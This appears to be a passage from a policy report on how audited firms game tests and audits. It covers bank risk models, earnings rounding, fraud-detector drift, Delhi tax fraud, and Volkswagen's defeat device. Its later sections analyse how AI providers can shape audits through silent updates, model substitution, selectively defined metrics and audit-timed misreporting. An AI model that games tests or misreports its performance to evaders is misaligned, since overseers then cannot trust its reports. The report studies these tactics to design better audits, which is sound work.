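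Where the estimates had no effect on capital, they matched or slightly exceeded actual defaults. Many companies also borrowed from two of these banks at once, one that used its estimate to set capital and one that did not yet do so. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, and the estimates used to set capital were 22 to 29 percent lower. An unexpected recession cannot explain that difference, because both banks were assessing the same company in the same year.

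### Gaming or error?

Behn and colleagues found that the models supervisors approved first were better at predicting which borrowers would default. These models ranked borrowers by risk roughly correctly but underestimated the overall level of risk, which lets a bank hold less capital.

Banks also underestimated default probabilities most for their safest borrowers, where doing so saved the most capital. The capital formula is steepest for safe borrowers, so lowering a small probability saves more capital than lowering a large one by the same amount. Banks with little capital to spare reported lower probabilities than better-capitalised banks did for the same company. The pattern reversed among the loans of the best-capitalised banks.

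Interest rates provide some evidence of how risky the banks believed the loans were. They charged an average of 8.8 percent on loans where their own risk estimates set the capital requirement and 7.9 percent on the others, although they reported the first group as safer. The researchers had to infer these rates from repayment schedules and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

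Behn and colleagues also considered a more innocent explanation. When several banks with honest but imperfect models compete for a borrower, the bank with the most optimistic model tends to win the loan, and only its estimate enters the register. This *winner's curse* could make the recorded estimates too low without any intent. It fits the finding that the errors were concentrated in loans made after the reform, but it fits the interest rates less well, because a bank that honestly considered a borrower safe would probably win the loan by charging less.

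Many of the banks therefore probably gamed the rule. Behn and colleagues write of banks that "optimized" their requirements and say their paper is not about outright fraud. Loan officers can put some of their own judgment into a model, such as their view of a company's managers, and leaving out such information when it is bad would be enough to lower an estimate. The estimates for existing loans did not drop when a portfolio moved to the new approach. Supervisors would easily have noticed a drop in those, whereas new loans had no earlier estimate for comparison.

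Supervisors had most of the data that exposed the problem, since the register belonged to the central bank, but they did not see the interest rate on each loan. They also assessed hundreds of models one by one, and a single model may cover too few loans to reveal the error. If a bank has 100 loans with a true default rate of 0.53 percent, there is a 59 percent chance that none of them defaults in a given year, in which case a reported probability of 0.06 percent looks accurate. Across all the banks, the safest quarter of the sample contained almost 60,000 yearly observations. The reported probabilities imply about 36 defaults among them, but roughly 315 occurred.

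External ratings seem to have restrained the banks. Behn and colleagues mention that the underestimates were smaller for companies rated by an external agency, perhaps because a supervisor could compare the bank's estimate with the rating. Only 0.1 percent of the companies in the sample had such a rating, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

Supervisors have since tightened the rules and their inspections. Beyer and Kund, in *Severity over quantity*, examined 267 inspections of euro-area banks' models between 2014 and 2020 in which the supervisor imposed higher capital requirements until the bank fixed a fault. These requirements totaled tens of billions of euros, while the European Central Bank's fines and other sanctions over the same period came to 44.3 million euros. The most serious faults mainly involved how banks handled their models' input data. Bad data can result from carelessness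 as well as gaming, so these cases do not show how many banks set out to mislead.

Beyer and Kund also cite supervisory data in which a sizeable share of models do not underestimate risk, and note that many banks add a safety margin to their estimates. They caution that much of the older research predates Basel III, the current set of rules, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. The German results are best read as evidence of what banks did when they had much to gain and nobody was pooling the data, not as an estimate of how inaccurate models are today.

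### Words that machines read

A supervisor who analyses documents has fewer ways to catch a misleading one. Companies already adjust their wording for software. Sean Cao and three co-authors found this in their word-list study, which covers about 360,000 annual and quarterly reports by US companies from 2003 to 2016. They treated an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day.

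Companies that expected more of these downloads avoided words on the 2011 list of negative terms and on companion lists covering lawsuits and uncertainty. They also made their files easier for software to process. Easier formatting is harmless and may help a regulator, but a change of tone that does not reflect a change in the business makes the text less informative.

The institutions behind the downloads were mostly investors, such as hedge funds and large banking groups, so the study does not show that companies write for supervisors. Companies have more reason to write for investors' software, because an investor's reaction can move a company's share price within minutes, whereas a supervisor's software may only flag a document for someone to read. But a supervisor who runs similar software on the same annual reports also gets the adjusted text. Banks also write their own board minutes,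 and could learn to keep certain words out of them.

### The missing fours

Companies can also gain a good deal by adjusting a number very slightly. US companies usually report earnings per share in whole cents. Zicklin School of Business' *Don't Fear the Four* explains that a company earning 13.4 cents a share reports 13 cents, but at 13.5 it reports 14. A company with 100 million shares that earns 13.4 cents a share needs only another $100,000 of profit to report the extra cent.

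If companies left their figures alone, the first digit after the decimal point would be a 4 about a tenth of the time. Malenko, Grundfest and Shen (2022), in *Quadrophobia*, found that 4 appears less often, and they use a company's history of missing fours as a measure of aggressive accounting, which predicts which companies will later correct their accounts, face SEC action or be sued by shareholders. The pattern is stronger where executives' pay depends more on the share price and where a company expects to break the terms of its debt.

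A missing four is not itself a violation. An earlier version of *Quadrophobia* notes that the rounding may result from proper accounting yet still accompany problems elsewhere in the accounts. An honest company also has about a 1.5 percent chance of going 40 quarters without a four, so about 60 of 4,000 honest companies would look suspicious by chance.

SEC economists repeated parts of the study and got similar results, according to Fox Business' *SEC probes whether companies rounded up earnings*, and the agency began asking companies about their rounding. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb pointed out at the time that earlier data-driven investigations had produced mixed results. From 2020 the SEC settled cases with several companies, including the flooring manufacturer Interface, over unsupported accounting adjustments that had raised reported earnings per share. Investigators could use the digits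 to decide where to look, but they had to examine a company's internal records to establish what it had done.

Now that the test is public, a company can defeat it by letting an occasional four stand. It gives up the extra cent in those quarters, much as a taxpayer who invents fewer deductions to avoid an audit pays some of the tax he would otherwise have evaded. But the company may give up very little, because it can choose quarters in which a cent makes little difference to investors.

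### Which reports can a supervisor check?

Of the reports discussed here, those on company loans are the easiest to check against evidence from outside the bank. If the borrower has a second lender, the supervisor can compare the two banks' ratings immediately. Within a year or so, the supervisor can also use defaults across a large enough pool of loans to check whether a bank's estimates were too low on average. Neither check works well for a new loan from a company's only bank, so banks have the most freedom to understate risk on these loans.

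Trades are also relatively easy to check, because the other party and often an exchange keep records of the same transaction. Deposits reported by branches and earnings per share are harder to check, because the bank or company supplies all the figures. Software can test whether they are consistent with one another or form an odd pattern, but a careful bank or company can make them fit. There may be no way to check board minutes and descriptions of risk against an outside source, except by interviewing the people who were present.

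A bank's report on its AI lending agents would fall into more than one of these groups. Defaults will eventually reveal whether the agents approve too many weak borrowers, but the bank's loan records will not show whether they wrongly turn people away, because there is no repayment data on loans that were never made.

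## Why do fraud detectors lose accuracy, and what restores it?

Card companies and online shops that screen payments for fraud usually learn within months which frauds they missed. A tax office or bank supervisor may never learn this about the firms it passes. Even with this feedback, payment fraud detectors lose accuracy, and companies have to keep retraining them. Retraining recovers part of the loss as long as new examples of fraud keep arriving, mostly from cardholders who dispute a charge.

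### From a payment to a retrained model

Software gives each card payment a risk score, and investigators look into the payments that trigger an alert. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, the investigators call the cardholder, label the payment genuine or fraudulent, and return the label to the system. The company immediately blocks any card under suspicion.

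Investigators have time to check only a small share of payments, as Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*. For the rest, the company depends on cardholders to notice unfamiliar charges and dispute them. The bank then returns the money in what the industry calls a *chargeback*. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) gives the wait for chargebacks as the reason models cannot capture the newest kinds of fraud.

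An earlier paper by Dal Pozzolo gives the delay in labels as several days, while *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* puts it at one to six months and calls it a "blind period", in which a model can deteriorate without anyone noticing. Suppose a new trick works for ten weeks before its inventors move on, and the labels take six weeks to arrive. Even a company that retrains its model the day they arrive gets at most four weeks of use out of what it learned.

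Investigators' labels arrive sooner, but they cover only payments that the model flagged as suspicious. Dal Pozzolo got the best results by training one model on investigators' labels and another on the late labels, then combining their scores.

### Three causes of decay

Customers change their habits. They travel, move their shopping online or start buying from a new kind of merchant, and payments that once looked odd become normal. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) calls this "natural drift".

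Fraudsters also adapt their methods to get past the detector. The same paper mentions that they occasionally retry an old trick to check whether the system still catches it. If a company trains its detector only on the latest data, the detector may therefore no longer catch an old trick when someone tries it again.

The remaining cause is the company's own blocking. Cardholders can't dispute a blocked payment, so the company doesn't find out whether it was fraudulent. This is a form of the selective labels problem that tax agencies have. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) reports that companies commonly treat blocked cases as confirmed fraud when they train the next model.

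Suppose 200 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and the detector blocks 300 payments, half of them genuine. The company records all 300 as fraud, and the 50 frauds the detector missed come back as chargebacks, so the records show 350 frauds, of which 150 were genuine payments. According to these records, the detector caught 86 percent of all fraud and blocked no genuine payments, when it actually caught 75 percent and half of its blocks were mistakes. The next model will learn from these wrong labels. In a simulation of such a system, *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* found that a gap in false positive rates between older and younger customers tended to widen as the wrong labels accumulated.

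A company can measure its mistakes by letting through a random sample of suspicious payments as a control group, but this lets fraud in. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022) describes this problem at Meta and proposes statistically estimating the share of fraud among blocked payments instead. Companies can also review payments manually, though Tocker finds this laborious and very noisy. A control group may be impossible for organised attacks, because a platform cannot collect data by deliberately letting a known attack proceed (*Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, 2026).

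### Detection as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was the first paper to model detection systematically as a game between a classifier and an adversary. In its example, a spam filter gives each word points according to how much more common it is in spam than in ordinary mail, and blocks messages whose total exceeds a cut-off. Each word the spammer adds subtracts 1 from their payoff, and getting a message through adds 20. The spammer knows the filter's points, so they look for the disguise that needs the fewest added words and use it if it needs fewer than 20.

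Suppose a spam message is 4 points over the cut-off, and words like "syntax" each take off half a point. Adding eight such words gets it through. The filter can respond by working out, for each innocent-looking message, which spam messages would turn into it if disguised with as few changes as possible. It then adds the probability of those messages to the chance that this one is spam. This makes a message more suspicious if it is padded with exactly the words a spammer would choose.

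Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The standard filter missed 94 spam messages, but once the simulated spammers added words, it missed all 481. The filter designed to counter such changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When spammers could only swap words for synonyms, the standard filter missed 408 spam messages and the redesigned filter missed 164.

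Real offenders would be harder to anticipate than the simulated ones, which behaved exactly as the filter expected. Each side also knew the other's costs, which Dalvi and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice. Their game is close to the strategic classification that Hardt and colleagues described eleven years later, except that in the earlier game only offenders change their behavior.

The paper also explains why tracking drift isn't enough. Methods for drift allow for data that changes over time, but not in response to the detector. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, the spammers added innocent-looking words. As these words became common in spam, the retrained filter started to treat them as suspicious, so the spammers dropped them, and a round later they looked innocent again. In one version, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

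### How much does retraining restore?

According to *When to Retrain* (2026), companies commonly retrain on a fixed schedule, partly because they have little evidence on when a smarter policy would do better. The old model keeps making decisions until the new one is ready.

The October 2026 benchmark *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* tested fraud models on four successive periods. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of fraud caught with the share of flags that are correct and reaches 1 for a perfect detector. Without retraining, a model's score fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the last. The best retrained model scored 0.22 in the last period, so retraining appears to have recovered less than a third of the loss.

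But the same retrained model scored 0.30 in the first period, so it declined just as much. The later periods were apparently harder for every model, and the old model's age explains little of its decline. Fraud also fell from 3.49 to 3.13 percent of cases between the second and third periods, which lowers the share of flags that are correct even if a detector works as well as before. These models flagged unusual cases and did not learn from labelled fraud, so the result may not hold for detectors trained on labelled fraud.

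Figures from systems in daily use are more encouraging, though harder to interpret. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes an e-commerce risk system that retrains whenever the seven-day average of its main performance indicator drops by 5 percent. After one retraining, the indicator climbed for about seven days. However, the system retrains only after a dip, and indicators often recover somewhat after a dip even without retraining.

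Some companies now design fraud detectors to account for how fraudsters respond, much as Dalvi and colleagues proposed. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that merges several risk scores and adapts as fraudsters react to its past decisions, while keeping the number of investigations within a limit. Ant International, a payments company, also trains its system on invented frauds. Its software infers the strategy behind past frauds and generates new payment sequences that follow it.

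*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 30-day test of this method on live payments. Training on the invented frauds raised one detector's detection rate, at a fixed setting, from 40.7 to 43.9 percent, and another's from 41.8 to 44.6 percent. This is the best evidence of the three, because the test used real traffic and compared detectors with and without the extra training. But the gain is only about 3 percentage points, and 30 days may be too short for fraudsters to find a way around the new version.

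### Fake firms in Delhi

Tax inspectors in Delhi had fraud labels only for firms they had already caught. Firms can deduct the value-added tax on their purchases, so there is a market for fake invoices. Suppose a copper supplier with $60 of sales buys a fake invoice showing $41 of purchases. It then owes tax on only $19. The shell company that issued the invoice reports $40 of purchases and owes tax on $1. The government collects tax on $20 instead of $60. Media reports put the annual loss in Delhi at around $300 million.

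Tax officials in Delhi listed risky firms by a few signs, such as an invalid address or little tax paid relative to turnover, and sent inspectors to check whether the firms existed. *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the tax office recorded which firms' registrations it cancelled but not which firms inspectors found genuine, so the data did not distinguish firms found genuine from firms never visited.

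In *Who is Bogus?*, Mahajan, Mittal and Reich (2018) trained a random forest to separate the cancelled firms from all others. The model ranked more than 315,000 firms by how suspicious they looked. Officials had cancelled 305 of the top 400, or 76 percent, and 48 of the next 400.

That model could learn from cases up to the end of the data. When the researchers limited the records to what the office knew at earlier dates, at most 157 of the top 400 firms (39 percent) were ones that officials later cancelled. Every firm that nobody caught counts as honest in both figures, so the true success rates may be higher. *Who's bogus?* (2018), a paper on the same work, estimates that acting on the model's list would have recovered $40 million.

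The fake firms seem to have known what officials looked for. They tended to have middling ratios of tax paid to turnover, which Mahajan and colleagues take as a sign that the firms avoided the extremes that officials monitored. This is fairly convincing, because officials searched for low ratios, so the firms they caught should mostly have had low ones. Mahajan and colleagues also expected that better targeting would lead offenders to set up new fake firms faster, and that the model would need regular updates.

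The team later sent inspectors to firms that such a model had flagged in an Indian state, and left a random group of firms uninspected for comparison. Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, report that the model was accurate in the field too, and that the firms it flagged often did not exist. Yet the inspections led to no significant increase in cancelled registrations or recovered tax. The paper attributes this to selection bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the tax department's procedures. A model trained on a department's past catches may well flag firms whose registrations the department would have cancelled anyway, so even accurate flags would add little.

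A much simpler program did change how fake firms behaved. In August 2021 the online portal for India's goods and services tax, which had replaced the old value-added tax, began automatically blocking sellers from issuing tax credits if they had not paid their own tax for two months. Gupta, Velayudhan and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Revenue Collection Capacity through Automation*, studied the effect in Delhi. The likely sources of fake credits were 0.3 percent of taxpayers but accounted for 60 percent of excess credits. After the change, many of them stopped filing returns, but they were no more likely than before to start paying tax.

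Over the next eight months, their customers paid 5 percent more net tax, reported no drop in sales, and did not find fake credits elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues estimate that overall evasion fell by 5 percent. The rule was public, and a seller could have avoided the block by filing a tax payment on understated sales. Few seem to have done so within the eight months, which is evidence against the view that firms always find the gap quickly. But the block closed only one channel, which had accounted for 12 to 14 percent of the excess credits.

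### What would replace the cardholder's complaint?

A card company can count the frauds it missed, because cardholders complain about them, but not the genuine payments it blocked. A regulator has the opposite problem. It audits the firms it flags, so it can count its false alarms but not the violators it failed to flag.

Cardholders report fraud because they can see the charge on a statement and want their money back. Some victims of AI systems have similar reasons to report their losses. If a bank's AI agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the customer will notice and complain. A rule that made the bank refund such losses would produce a dated record of each one, and regulators could train and test a screen on those records, much as card companies do with fraud reports.

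When an AI agent refuses someone a loan on illegal grounds, the applicant sees only the refusal. Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the authorities, but the applicant would need to know how the agent treated other people. Suppose a bank's agents refuse 10,000 people, 200 of them unlawfully. If 5 percent of those 200 complain, and 1 percent of the rest do, the regulator receives 108 complaints, of which 10 are justified. It would have to investigate all 108 to label the ten unlawful refusals, and people who complain may not resemble those who don't.

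The serious incident reports that Article 73 requires are a poor substitute for cardholders' fraud reports. Cardholders gain from reporting fraud, but a provider that reports an incident may have to admit a fault and may prompt an investigation.

Feedback on AI systems will often be slower as well. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) compares card payments, which can take days to label, with insurance claims, which take months or years, and clinical predictions, which may take years. AI systems that handle claims or predict illness will have the same delays, and a provider may have replaced the model several times before anyone knows how well the first version performed.

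Card companies also see the same trick many times. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, uses data on more than 75 million payments over three years, or about 68,000 a day. If one in a thousand were fraudulent, the company would see about 68 frauds a day. In *SR-Fraud* (2026), a language model proposes detection rules, and each rule must match at least ten known frauds before it is first adopted. A regulator that confirmed 50 violations a year, spread evenly over ten types, would need two years to collect ten of one type. It may find cases faster where many deployers buy the same product, since a fault confirmed at one bank is a good reason to check the others.

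A card company can also block first and investigate later, because a mistaken block only means a phone call or a new card for the customer. A regulator that suspended lending systems based on the screen in the earlier example, where 15 percent of flags were correct, would mostly shut down lenders that obey the law. The Indian tax portal could block firms automatically because it only had to check its own records to see whether a payment had arrived. An AI regulator could do the same for a missing registration or an overdue report, but not for discrimination, which someone has to establish case by case.

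## How can a provider shape what an automated audit of its AI sees?

A tax return stays the same once filed, which is why a late audit in Italy could show what an earlier one would have found. An AI system may change before the auditor finishes. The provider can alter the system within hours and run different versions for different customers. The provider also often keeps the logs and decides how to calculate the figures it reports. These practices are normal in software and mostly have honest uses, but they can make an audit misleading even if nobody falsifies a document.

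### A product that keeps changing

Companies mostly use large AI models through an *API*, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model on the provider's computers. The provider can update the model's weights, safety rules or servers without changing the API. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an early example. Between March and June 2023, the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, though the model's version name stayed the same.

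*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclose about such changes. Seven publish numerical results of safety tests, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one the developer tested. Only Anthropic names a fixed version that it tested, but some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions. A model's name does not reliably identify its version either. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

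A provider can make many changes to its AI system without changing the model's weights, such as editing the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, adjusting a filter, or sending some requests to a different model. Abraham and Bucknall argue that current rules mostly apply to the model, while users deal with the whole system around it. For the bank's lending agents, one new sentence in the instructions could change refusal rates more than a new model would.

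Their scores measure public disclosure, so a low score is not evidence of misconduct. One host, Replicate, already labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so tying a test result to a particular version is technically possible.

A thorough audit can take several months, and freezing the system until it ends would also block repairs. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, propose that the owner tell the auditor which family of models it may switch to. The auditor then works out which of those models would preserve the property under audit. For a lending system, that property might be *statistical parity*, the difference between two groups' approval rates. If the audited model approves 60 percent of men and 55 percent of women, the auditor looks for models that keep the difference at about 5 points. Ajarra and Basu prove that an auditor can do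 this for any finite family of models. But the owner has to describe its plans truthfully, and two models with the same difference in approval rates may turn down quite different people.

Abraham and Bucknall would instead base a provider's obligations on the size of the change. A large shift in test results or in what the model refuses to do would require a new evaluation, a smaller shift would require updated documents, and any change to instructions or filters would require a logged notice. They concede that a provider might then keep its results on the reference tests steady while the system changed in ways those tests don't measure.

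### Different versions for different users

A regulator that tests one version of an AI system may learn little about the others. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently on the two services. Abraham and Bucknall's sample includes seven developers that run both an API and a chatbot, and none of them discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. Tests of a public chatbot are therefore weak evidence about the service a bank buys.

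A service may answer some requests with a different model from the one the customer paid for. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies this practice, called *partial substitution*. No single response can reveal it, and an unusual response proves little because honest services also run the same model with different settings. The test therefore sends 200 requests and counts the responses that the model the service claims to use would be unlikely to write.

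On 26 honest services, the test's false positive rate was at most 6.9 percent. When a tenth of the responses came from another model, its detection rate was at least 69 percent in 13 of 16 settings. If 5 percent of services substituted models and the test performed at exactly those rates, about a third of its flags would be correct. That is good for a screen that takes less than 16 cents in API charges and a few minutes of computing per run, but it is far from proof. The auditor also has to score the responses on its own computer, which requires a copy of the named model. Copies of the two models in the study are easy to get, but for a closed model the auditor would need the developer's help.

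Contracts can also hinder audits. Six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict outside testing or could be read that way. Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking, while the other five forbid using the service to build competing products. A regulator with a legal right of access can ignore such terms, but an independent researcher may not want to risk breaching them.

### Who keeps the records and defines the measure

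According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the post-market monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires uses data from deployers or other sources, and its plan is part of the provider's technical documentation. An automated auditor that reads the results will mostly be reading data the provider selected and processed.

The provider may also choose what to count. Suppose 1,000 people from one ethnic group apply for a loan, the bank's agents refuse 300, and another 100 give up partway. The refusal rate is 30 percent if the bank divides refusals by all applicants, 33 percent if it leaves out the people who gave up, and 40 percent if it counts them as refused. All three definitions are defensible, and software that only checked the arithmetic would accept any of them. A regulator can prescribe one definition only after it has thought of the alternatives.

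### Which audit rules catch which misreporting

Burnat and Davidson built their benchmark, a standard set of simulations, to compare ways of auditing a firm that reports again and again. There are 12 rounds, which stand for six years of half-yearly reports. In each round, the simulated firm reports a rate, such as the share of its decisions that were wrong, and the number of cases behind it. The auditor examines some of the rounds, learns the true rate in those, and flags the report if

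|r − m| > 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n),

where r is the reported rate, m is the true rate and n is the number of cases. The right-hand side is a margin for chance, which an honest report should exceed only about 5 percent of the time.

At a rate near 0.5, the margin is 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100, so the rule catches a gap of 0.05 in a report based on 1,000 cases but not in one based on 100. A report needs about 385 cases for the rule to catch a gap of that size.

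A misreport can go undetected because the auditor doesn't examine that round, or because the report is based on too few cases. More frequent audits help only with the first problem. An auditor that examined all 12 rounds would still never flag a gap of 0.05 in reports based on 100 cases.

Burnat and Davidson test a remedy for each problem. With a minimum sample, the auditor flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases. With escalation, the auditor plans only two audits but examines every later round once it sees a gap of more than 0.04. The table shows what happened to a gap of 0.05.

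| Where the gap appears | Audit every third round | Every third round, with a minimum sample | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round, 1,000 cases | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Every round, 100 cases | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Only in unexamined rounds, public schedule | Missed | Missed | Missed |

With 1,000 cases per round, escalation left four wrong reports unexamined, compared with eight under the regular schedule. With 100 cases per round, the auditor noticed the gap and examined eight rounds instead of two, but the gap stayed within the margin every time. This happened partly because the rule tests each round separately. Pooling the eight rounds would give the auditor 800 cases and a margin of about 0.035, which is small enough to catch the gap.

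The minimum sample disadvantages small firms. If a small lender's agents decide 300 loans every half-year, the auditor will flag every report the lender files, even if the lender is honest. The regulator could let such a lender combine two periods, but this would delay the discovery of problems.

In the last row of the table, the simulated firm knew the audit schedule and misreported only when there was no audit, so the auditor never caught it under any of the rules. Burnat and Davidson then drew four audit dates at random, kept them secret, and tested two firms that didn't know the dates. One misreported in every round, while the other guessed four dates and reported honestly only on those. The auditor caught both firms in all 30 runs, after an average of 1.3 rounds for the first and 2.1 for the second.

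This result follows almost entirely from arithmetic, so it is less impressive than it sounds. The first firm was bound to fail its first audit, and the second had a 1 in 495 chance of escaping, since it had to guess all four dates correctly. A firm that misreported in only one of the 12 rounds would escape two times in three. With secrecy, the firm could no longer be certain of escaping, but whether that would deter a real firm depends on the penalty and the gain from each false report.

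Audits also flag honest firms. In simulations, between 16.5 and 19.5 percent of firms that reported truthfully from a sample of 1,000 cases had at least one false flag over four audits. At those rates, a regulator with 10,000 honest deployments would have to clear between 1,650 and 1,950 of them. A stricter threshold reduced the share to at most 6.5 percent, but some misreporting then took longer to detect. One simulated firm made five estimates of its rate each round and reported the most favourable, much as a bank might choose among definitions of a refusal. Its reports were too favourable by 0.045 on average. With audits every third round, the stricter threshold raised the average time to detect this firm from 2.7 rounds to 4.2.

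All the data are synthetic. Burnat and Davidson chose values that would reveal each weakness, so their results don't measure how often firms misreport in these ways. Real companies have prepared for tests they knew about, but the benchmark does not draw on those cases. Its simulated firms follow fixed plans, have no profits or fines to weigh, and don't change their behavior when the auditor catches them.

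The simulated auditor also has an unrealistic advantage because it knows the true rate exactly in every round it examines. A real auditor would have to estimate it, for instance by re-examining some of the firm's decisions. If it re-examined a separate sample of 200, the margin for a report based on 1,000 cases would grow from 0.031 to about 0.076, so a gap of 0.05 would pass. Regulators therefore need a minimum sample size for their own audits as well as for firms' reports.

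### Why a deployer may stop checking

Deployers could do some of the checking themselves, since they see the system at work every day. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses an economic model to explain why deployers may not bother.

In the model, a provider first decides how open its system will be to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm. A deployer then buys the system and decides how closely to monitor it. If the system causes harm and there is evidence of it, the regulator fines the provider and the deployer recovers part of its loss. The deployer recovers less when switching to another provider would be expensive, because it can't credibly threaten to leave.

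A deployer that is locked in to a provider gains little from evidence, so it monitors less. Less evidence then comes to light, so the provider expects fewer fines and spends less on prevention. The provider also makes its system only as open as buyers require, because more openness costs money and makes fines more likely. Burnat and Davidson call this outcome *proxy compliance*, in which the provider meets every visible requirement but prevents less harm than would be best for society.

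In a numerical example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the provider does nothing. When switching is so expensive that the deployer can recover at most a tenth of its loss, the chance is 37 percent. When switching is cheaper and the deployer can recover up to half, it is 27 percent. Adding strong independent audits reduces the chance of harm to zero.

The audits alone account for that zero. Audits less than half as strong would also eliminate the harm under the paper's formula, however expensive it was to switch. The numbers are illustrative, but audits do so well because an independent audit does not depend on the deployer or on evidence that the provider controls, whereas easier switching works only if the deployer responds by monitoring more. Burnat and Davidson warn that real audits can become a ritual too, because auditor and auditee may both want to appear rigorous.

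In the model, a deployer monitors little when it is locked in, but also when the provider has already prevented nearly all harm. A regulator that sees little monitoring can't tell which of these is the reason.

The paper's other remedies are mandatory incident reports and liability for the harm itself. EU law has moved only partway towards such liability. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and does not require victims to prove fault, but they must still prove a defect, damage of a kind the directive covers, and a causal link. A loan applicant wrongly refused by an AI agent would probably be unable to prove that kind of damage. In October 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove.

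### Who answers for a model the deployer cannot inspect?

Suppose the software company that sold the lending agents to the bank built them on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. The developer, the software company and the bank each have their own duties under the AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that none of them can manage the risks alone, because the developer cannot foresee everything its model will do inside a particular agent with its own tools. The firms therefore have to keep exchanging information after release.

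A software company that builds a high-risk system on another developer's model is the provider of that system, so it has to show that the system complies. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through this problem for a hiring system with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The model's developer has to give the software company only a general description of the model, how it was made and where the data came from. Fuller documents, which cover the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices, go only to the AI Office and national authorities. A regulator may therefore know more about the model than the company that has to prove the system lawful.

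Under the Act, the two companies are supposed to fill this gap with a written agreement. The Act also encourages the AI Office to recommend standard terms, but none had appeared when Punzi and colleagues wrote in November 2026. Without such terms, a small software company has to negotiate with a developer that has far more bargaining power and can refuse requests by citing trade secrets.

The bank is one step further from the model. According to *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a deployer may largely rely on the documents it receives about the underlying model and pass them on, and does not normally have to account for training data it never controlled. This is sensible, because a duty that a firm cannot fulfil will produce only paperwork. But it also means a document can pass from developer to software company to bank to regulator without anyone checking it against the model. Article 86 of the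 Act still requires the bank to explain its decision to an applicant who asks why the agents refused a loan.

A deployer that substantially modifies a system can take on the legal duties of a provider. This stops a deployer from altering a system and then blaming the seller. It may also discourage a deployer, such as a bank, from correcting a fault, even when it understands the fault better than the seller does.

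*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that owning a deployed system should not by itself make a firm responsible for layers it cannot control, and proposes a register of who holds each layer. A regulator could use the register to find out whom to ask, but not to determine whether a gap in refusal rates came from the developer's model, the software company's instructions or the bank's own data.

Responsibility is also split between the AI Office, which supervises the general-purpose model, and the national authorities that supervise banks. If a fault in the model affects the bank's refusals, the authority that notices it may have no direct power over the company that can fix it.

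The bank can test what the agents do, even if it cannot inspect the model. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that deployers write down how a system must behave and test each update against those rules before accepting it. The bank could use paired applications for this, as the regulator does. So it is reasonable to hold the bank responsible for refusal rates that it can measure, and the developer for announcing changes that the bank cannot see. The bank can refuse an update only if the developer lets customers stay on a fixed version. Abraham and Bucknall found that five of the nine developers in their sample document this option. Without it, the bank has to keep repeating its tests, because it may not know when the model has changed.

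## What have companies done when they knew how they would be tested?

Two large companies have left unusually full records of how they handled a test they understood. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software turned the pollution controls fully on only when it detected the official laboratory test, and the company pleaded guilty to crimes in a US court. According to internal documents that Reuters reviewed, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, searched its own public database of advertisements with the words it expected regulators to use, and deleted the scams it found. Meta disputes what the documents mean.

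### A car with two modes

The standard US test for nitrogen oxides (NOx), a pollutant in exhaust, takes place on rollers in a laboratory. The car follows a fixed, public sequence of speeds.

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter US emissions limits. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised that they could not meet the limits with an engine that enough Americans would want to buy. They therefore wrote software that detected the published test sequence. The car met the limits during the test, but in normal driving it switched to much weaker emissions controls and emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

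Volkswagen kept improving the software after the cars were on the road. Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of them, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in test mode, which strained the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched only when it detected a test. The company installed this change in existing cars as an update and told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions. A regulator that had approved one of these cars in 2010 would have had to test it again to check the updated software, and the car would still have passed.

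### What the road measurements found

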